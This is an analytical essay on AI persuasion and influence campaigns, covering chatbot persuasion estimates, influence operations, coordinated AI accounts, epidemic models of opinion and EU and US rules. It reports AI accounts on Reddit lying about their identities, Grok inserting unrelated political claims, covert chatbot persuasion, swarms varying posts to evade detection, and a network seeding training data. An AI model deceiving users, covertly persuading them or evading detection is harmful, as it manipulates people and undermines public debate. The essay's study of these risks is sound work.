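The campaign gains between 440 and 630 supporters, or about 0.05% of the city. This may be too high, because it assumes that people who respond to an advert are as persuadable as paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues judged from the transcripts that the survey participants were more willing to engage. The value of R is also an assumption. Using the 60% that Nickerson measured for voting within households would raise the total to about 1,100.

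If everyone in the city held the conversation, the campaign would gain 50,000 supporters, so unwillingness to talk cuts its effect by a factor of more than 100. Doubling the chatbot's lasting effect would add only another 440 supporters, before any onward spread. Tappin (2025) argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

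Ordinary video adverts reach people who never agreed to a conversation, but these people pay less attention than participants in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. If an advert also had a lasting effect of 5 points in an experiment, and everyone in the city saw it, it would gain 500 supporters at the lowest estimate and 7,000 at the median.

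This choice also determines which method is cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with an advert. But they apply the 1% figure to the advert and assume that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect. With the median of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Their figures therefore do not show that chatbots are cheaper, but they do show that chatbots are much harder to scale up.

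A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise it. If 200,000 people in the city used it as often as Velez and colleagues' participants did, a covert shift of 1 point would change 2,000 minds. That is several times the gain from the advertised chatbot and could decide a very close election, although the uncertainty range runs from no effect to about 7,400 minds.

### Real influence operations

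During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter using fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An epidemic model fitted to the number of posts would not have shown that so few users saw most of the content.

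Finding no detectable effect doesn't prove that there was none. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. Measures of opinion and turnout could miss these effects. Still, the operation shows that a large output can have little measurable influence.

AI has since become a regular tool in such operations. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The fact-checking outlet SEE Check reports that state-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, use AI to write propaganda faster and translate it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

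Some operations seem to be aimed at AI models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. If so, the network's operators hope chatbots will repeat its claims to their users, which would reach more people than the websites do.

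A chatbot's operator can influence its users more directly. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite this as a crude example of the subtler influence they tested.

These reports show that people use AI for influence, but they don't measure how many people it persuades. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. In the studies closest to real elections, AI models talked to voters before the 2024 and 2025 votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. Tadepalli reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political adverts. But the researchers recruited the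 voters, so the results show how persuasive a conversation is, not how many people would choose to have one.

An experiment on Reddit came nearer to real use. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts also lied about themselves, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The experiment shows that undisclosed AI accounts can persuade real users, but these users had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention as they usually would.

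### Coordinated AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues warn about a more ambitious use, which they call a malicious AI swarm, where a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories pursues a common goal with little human supervision. The accounts vary their wording and posting times, which helps them avoid software that looks for identical behaviour. They can also test different messages and spread the ones that work.

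The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly from what others seem to think, so many accounts that appear independent could make a rare opinion look common. This resembles complex contagion, except that one operator controls all the sources.

The operator's gain from using several accounts depends on how much people value a second source. Suppose one message has a 2% chance of convincing a reader, so two from the same account have about a 4% chance. If the second message comes from a different account and the apparent confirmation doubles its chance, the total is about 6%. Wan and colleagues noted that real peer influence is rarely stronger than that, so a swarm might persuade 50% more people than a single persistent account.

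Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They expect some trends to counter the harms, such as a return to trusted news sources, and note that platforms would have a reason to act if users left in large numbers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

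In a survey cited in *Don’t Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections by Simon and Altay, 79% of AI researchers were seriously concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Sceptics accept that AI can persuade but doubt that this will matter much. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news, which would make lasting changes in public opinion difficult. They think AI will matter more by helping less capable groups produce content and monitor people, and by letting states build official views into the technology.

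The evidence on chatbots supports the sceptics, but it only partly addresses the warning about swarms. A chatbot has to wait for someone to start a conversation on the right subject, whereas a swarm can post where people are already reading, so the 0.88% response to the advert is a poor guide to a swarm's reach. But a swarm's posts compete with everyone else's for limited attention, and readers may discount accounts they suspect are automated. Repeating a message under many identities accounted for most of the effect in EvoCorps, but the readers there were language models. An experiment that showed real people the same message from one account or from several would provide much better evidence.

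### Whether campaigns use the models

Many published studies that combine a model of opinion spread with an algorithm for steering it are simulations. Hochreiter and Waldhauser, Kandhway and Kuri, and Muppasani and colleagues all tested their plans on simulated people. Some later studies started from real networks or real opinions, but none of them tested its plan on a real population.

Governments fund research on persuasion. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both Hackenburg studies, which measured how persuasive AI is in single conversations but did not model how opinions spread afterwards. The institute doesn't let its researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

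In the real campaigns described above, operators used AI to write, translate, impersonate and converse. The published accounts do not describe any operator using epidemic equations or optimal control to plan a campaign. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because political parties and intelligence services have little reason to publish their planning methods. The best-documented use of such theory on real people is the seeding of health and farming programmes in villages.

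Campaigns may also gain little from the models. In Kandhway and Kuri's example, the best timing raised the score by only about 5% over constant effort. A campaign whose advert persuades fewer than 1% of people to start a conversation would not need a model to know that it could double its effect by raising that share to 2%.

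## Objections to treating opinions as disease, and the rules on steering them

Few campaigns are known to use these models, but there are objections to them even as theory. Some are to comparing opinions with disease, and others are to trying to steer people at all. The laws that now limit campaigns mostly address the objections to steering.

### Calling a view an infection

Hochreiter and Waldhauser apply the label "negative opinions" both to radical political views and to a customer's harsh criticism of a company. But the customer may be right, and a complaint about a faulty product protects other buyers. In the model, a company that silences the customer and a democracy that contains xenophobia both achieve a lower mean infection level. The scale also counts people with moderate views as slightly infected. Hochreiter and Waldhauser give approval of the better working conditions that Marx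 called for as an example of a trace of radicalism.

Their paper uses a zombie virus in place of real politics. It treats the views the planner is fighting as bad without identifying them, so readers have no way to dispute that judgement.

A defender can reply that "infection" is only a technical word. Goffman and Newill applied it to ideas that most people welcome, such as Darwin's, and anyone who dislikes the label can reverse the opinion scale so that 0 becomes 1. Reversing the scale works in models where people average their opinions, but not in Hochreiter and Waldhauser's model, where only advocates influence others and only a treatment can bring an advocate back. The need for a planner is therefore built into that model's equations, whatever words are used. A fairer model would let people on both sides persuade each other and use data to estimate how often each side succeeds.

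### Views that people hold for a reason

Anthropology and Gerontology's *Going Viral* points out that the study of "infodemics" treats beliefs the way medicine treats infections, as external things beyond a person's control. But people also form views by weighing evidence, and none of the epidemic models in this field has a term for whether a view is true.

Suppose two towns each hear a rumour that their tap water is unsafe, and only one rumour is true. If both rumours have an R0 of 2, they spread equally far in the SIR model, and halving β would stop either one. An algorithm that minimises belief would score equally well in both towns, although people in one would go on drinking unsafe water.

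The best reply is that a model can describe how a view spreads without judging it. The share of people who will hear a rumour may be predictable even if each of them has reasons for repeating it. Reasons can also affect the parameters, since a rumour about tap water may spread faster if people can confirm it at home. This reply defends prediction well but optimisation less well, because an algorithm lowers the transmission rate β regardless of why it was high. A planner could add accuracy to the objective, but someone would then have to decide what is accurate, and no fact would settle questions of value, such as whether a state should pay everyone a basic income.

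Health metaphors can also make agreement look like a goal in itself, though few people would want to eliminate disagreement the way a health authority rightly wants to eliminate measles. *Combating contamination and contagion*, a study of metaphors for misinformation, argues that using them uncritically rewards speed and "epistemic homogeneity", meaning that everyone believes the same things. Several of the control models build this goal into their objective, which penalises each person's distance from a target opinion. A population with a range of views therefore always scores worse than one that agrees on the target.

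### The same method for any purpose

An algorithm that lowers support for a view can raise it after a small change to its instructions, so the mathematics is as useful to a censor as to a vaccination campaign. Estrada and colleagues raise this problem at the end of their review. Much of the research they describe is about how best to steer a population towards a chosen opinion. They expect this work to interest many members of the "manosphere", a group of online communities known for hostility to women, and add that manipulation on social media affects women disproportionately. They still think researchers should study deception to protect vulnerable groups, but they urge colleagues to work on breaking these strategies too. Their example is a 2024 model by Düring and others in which the structure of the network breaks up a consensus.

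Hegselmann and colleagues used the example of measles to defend their work on optimal campaigns. Vaccination rates in the United States, Germany and other countries were too low, so health authorities ran campaigns and had to decide which networks of sceptics to concentrate on, in what order and with which arguments. Anyone who plans such a campaign has an optimisation problem, whether or not they use equations. Hegselmann and colleagues also argued that professional disinformation agencies already exist, keep their expertise secret and probably learn, so the public needs to know what optimal campaigning can do, both to run good campaigns and to protect itself from bad ones.

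The argument from health campaigns is the stronger of the two, because knowing how a campaign works protects people only if somebody can recognise one and respond. In the problem Hegselmann and colleagues studied, the plan that won all eleven voters influenced them in no obvious order, so an observer would have struggled to recognise it. Still, publishing the methods has probably not helped manipulators much so far. Estrada and colleagues find it "perhaps reassuring" that manipulation is so hard in the models, especially when the planner can reach only a few people. They add that the most effective controls in the models, which act directly on opinions, may work less well in practice.

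Researchers can also publish some of their work and withhold the rest. The UK AI Security Institute let its researchers publish how persuasive AI models are but kept back most of the transcripts. This seems sensible, because a competent mathematician could rederive a campaign's equations in days, whereas tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion are expensive to collect.

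Some modellers have proposed rules for their own work. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, ask researchers to consider how others might misuse a model, whom it could harm, and whether the way they present it could cause harm. They recommend labelling a model of opinion as a "toy exploratory model", which shows what could happen under its assumptions, rather than as an account of how public opinion forms. They also suggest involving the people whom a model affects. For a model of vaccine scepticism, that would mean consulting vaccine sceptics.

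Their warning draws on Schelling's 1971 model, in which mild preferences about neighbours produce strongly segregated towns. Some people have used the model to suggest that racial segregation is inevitable or harmless, although most scholars blame discrimination in policy, finance and planning for segregation in the United States. A label might stop a company or a ministry from presenting a simulation as proof that a view needs suppressing, though it will not stop a determined manipulator.

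### Steering people without their knowledge

A campaign with a true message can still wrong its audience if it bypasses their judgement. Hegselmann and colleagues reply that their strategic agent only states opinions in public, which they distinguish from manipulating people by any available method. But the agent states whichever opinion will move the voters most, and the voters take each one as sincere. Hegselmann and colleagues accept that such agents are "completely opportunistic".

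They suggest that anyone who finds this unacceptable could allow the agent to state only opinions within a set distance of its true one. They doubt that anybody would set the distance at zero, since people often use arguments they don't accept to lead someone towards what they believe is true.

The eleven-voter problem gives an idea of how much the honesty rule would limit an agent. In the two-period example, the agent wins a fourth voter by stating 0.45 and then 0.4875. If its true opinion is 0.5, both statements are within 0.05 of it. But to pull a voter who stands at 0, it must state about 0.15, which is 0.35 away from its true opinion. A rule that keeps statements within 0.05 of the agent's true opinion would therefore allow the plan that wins a fourth voter and probably rule out the plan that wins everyone.

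Real campaigners may lose little persuasive power by being open. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation persuaded people far more than the covert argument did, and Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was an AI. A health authority that states its name and purpose can therefore answer this objection and still use most of its methods.

Openness is harder for platforms that adjust what people see. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment installed the software that changed their feeds, but ordinary users rarely know that a platform has moved a post down, and they can't dispute the ranking.

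### The "infodemic"

The best-known policy use of the comparison is the word "infodemic". The political analyst David Rothkopf coined it in 2003, during the SARS outbreak. The World Health Organization adopted it in February 2020 to mean too much information, some accurate and some not, which makes reliable guidance hard to find. Google Scholar lists 54 works containing the word up to the end of 2019 and more than 23,000 from 2019 to 2023.

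Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, argue that the epidemic metaphor fails in several ways. An epidemic has a definite cause, whereas information comes from many independent sources with different aims, so it is hard to say what belongs to the infodemic. Information is also not infectious, because people choose what to read, believe and share. And much of it spreads by broadcast, so it can reach many people quickly without passing from person to person.

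The disease metaphor can mislead a health authority about what to do. Treating false claims as a pathogen suggests containing them, but if people choose what to believe partly by whom they trust, a familiar doctor or a reliable newspaper may achieve more. Studies during the pandemic found that many people had a fairly good idea of where to find reliable information. Some people in the UK and the Netherlands avoided the news to protect their mental health, not because they didn't want to be informed. Camargo and Simon (2021) concluded in *Are We Really Living in an ‘Infodemic’?* that the term could do more harm than good.

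Simon and Camargo concede that the word "infodemic" helped bring experts together early in the pandemic and that epidemic models can be useful for studying how information spreads. The World Health Organization's definition also concerns the amount of information and does not mention contagion, so part of the criticism applies only to looser uses of the word.

The reassuring findings may not hold everywhere, as Simon and Camargo acknowledge. In Samoa, vaccination collapsed as anti-vaccine sentiment spread. But that case also supports their emphasis on trust, because the nurses' fatal mistake gave parents a real reason for fear, which slowing down posts about the deaths would not have removed.

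### What the rules cover

In the EU and the United States, the rules apply to particular steps in carrying out a campaign. No law in either place bans epidemic models of opinion or the search for an optimal campaign.

| Rules | Personal data | Targeting | Message | Automated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Left to other laws | Only if manipulative and seriously harmful | Bans harmful manipulation; some AI content needs a label | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
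| EU political advertising regulation | Separate consent | No profiling by sensitive traits | Labels, but no limits on content | Little |
| EU Digital Services Act | Limits for adverts | Feeds without profiling | Large platforms must assess risks | Part of the risk assessment |
| US federal law | Few limits | Few limits | Mostly protected speech | AI voices in automated calls |
| AI companies' policies | Little | Some bans on targeting voters | Bans on deceptive campaigns | Bans on covert operations |

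### Harmful manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August that year. In the non-binding European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

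- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also cover systems that learn deceptive techniques in training because those techniques improve their performance, even if nobody intended the manipulation. A company that selects a chatbot's replies purely for persuasiveness, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in an experiment, therefore could not defend itself by saying that it never asked for deception.

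The requirement of harm excludes most political persuasion. The European Commission's guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treat wider harm to society mainly as something that can accompany these. The ban would probably not apply to Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot. The chatbot may well have used a manipulative technique, but it hardly changed support for basic income, and the guidelines require a substantial effect on behaviour. A changed opinion about basic income is also neither an injury nor a financial loss. The ban could apply to a chatbot that pushed people towards violence.

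The guidelines allow lawful persuasion, which presents accurate information openly and lets people judge it for themselves. They also take consent into account, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

The ban has little effect on planning. A schedule calculated from Kandhway and Kuri's equations does not manipulate anybody by itself, and people rather than AI may write the adverts. The Act also classifies AI systems for influencing votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It exempts tools that only organise or optimise campaign logistics and whose output voters never see directly. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 for vote-influencing systems.

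The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a campaign with an editor can avoid labelling its text.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it.

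### Paid political messages in the EU

The European Union's regulation on political advertising comes closest to covering the methods an optimised campaign would use. It defines "ad-delivery techniques" as optimisation techniques that use personal data to increase an advert's circulation, reach or visibility. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900* (2024).

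A campaign may use personal data to target or deliver online political adverts only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising. People who refuse must be able to use the service without political adverts. The regulation also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age.

Even with consent, a campaign may not profile people by sensitive data, which under EU law includes political opinions, religion, health and ethnic origin. This rules out directly using the control models that steer each person's opinion towards a target, because those models require each person's current opinion as an input. The condition on collecting data would also seem to prevent a campaign from targeting adverts at people named by their friends, which is how the seeding trials chose people in villages.

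Every political advert must carry a label that names its sponsor and discloses any targeting. The label must stay on when other people share the advert, which matters for a message designed to spread. Viewers must also be able to find out why the advert was targeted, which groups were selected, and whether an AI system did the targeting. These rules make part of the planner's objective public, which partly answers the objection about covert steering.

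These rules probably protect privacy more than they limit persuasion. Personal information made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots only slightly more persuasive, so a campaign loses little persuasive power without it. The regulation does not restrict what adverts claim, so a false advert can meet every requirement.

It also covers only messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote, a law or a regulation. A campaign to change attitudes towards a company, or towards a minority when no vote or law is at stake, may fall outside it. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are also excluded. A platform that hosts posts for free is not providing a political advertising service, so it does not have to check or label them, even if they come from a network of fake accounts.

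Google and Meta, the largest advertising platforms, chose to stop carrying political adverts in the EU when the rules came into full effect. This gives campaigns more reason to use unpaid posts, which the regulation hardly affects. According to *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* on Kris Yotam's wiki, some groups fear that the regulation's broad definition of political advertising will discourage speech about abortion or domestic violence when a law on the subject is under discussion.

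### Duties of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the risks their services pose to society, including to public debate and elections. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment must consider their ranking systems, their advertising, and deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Of the three EU laws, this one is the most relevant to the coordinated AI accounts that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

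The Act also gives users some protection from steering by the platform. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the rules must normally tell the author why, so it generally cannot lawfully apply this kind of friction in secret.

However, the Act sets no threshold for harm to public debate. Each platform estimates the effect of its own systems, and even large randomised experiments have struggled to detect effects on attitudes. A company that tuned its feed to shift opinions would itself make the first assessment of whether doing so was a risk. The people who run a campaign have no duties under this part of the Act.

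### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political persuasion, including many false statements, from government regulation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression. Congress would therefore struggle to copy the European duties on platforms. A law against covert political argument by chatbots would also face a serious challenge. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

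The existing rules are narrow. Foreign nationals may not spend money to influence American elections. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that automated calls with AI-generated voices generally need the recipient's consent. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using undisclosed bots to deceive voters.

None of these rules restricts targeting by political opinion. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American campaign can often buy the kind of data that a European one may not use.

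### What AI companies prohibit

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models for covert influence operations, and both publish reports on operations they have detected. Anthropic has loosened its limits on ordinary political work, but since September 2025 its policy has specifically banned deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is a danger to test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous capabilities, covered persuasion until April 2025, when the company left it to its usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code,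 so it has committed in Europe to assess a risk that it dropped from its own framework.

These policies can stop a message or an automated account at the source, but only if the company notices it. An operator who runs a downloaded model privately avoids them, and may lose little, because Hackenburg and colleagues' method of selecting replies works on small, freely available models.

A company's policies for its customers also do not bind the company itself. When Grok inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations, its own operator was responsible for the system.

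### Governments as planners

The rules are weakest when a government does the steering, and Hochreiter and Waldhauser wrote partly for a state that wants to contain radical views. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exception covers even the practices the Act bans. Each EU country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and the maximum fine for an EU institution is €1.5 million.

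The political advertising regulation does not cover official information from public authorities unless they design it to influence a vote, a law or a regulation. A ministry may therefore run a vaccination campaign without political labels, but it must label a paid campaign for its own bill. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises how large platforms reduce risks to public debate, and in a serious crisis it can require them to take extra measures. These powers give the Commission some influence over how platforms handle contested speech.

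American law lets the government argue openly for its own policies but restricts covert influence and coercion. Federal law forbids intelligence agencies to run covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but it has no similar ban on covert action aimed at opinion abroad. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views on the government's behalf. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case from the same year about federal pressure on social media companies, the Court found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide when urging a platform to remove posts becomes censorship.

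These laws give little protection against a foreign state. A government that runs its own model on its own servers and posts through unpaid accounts needs neither an advertising service nor an AI company's permission, so the platforms that carry its posts are the main parties a regulator can reach.
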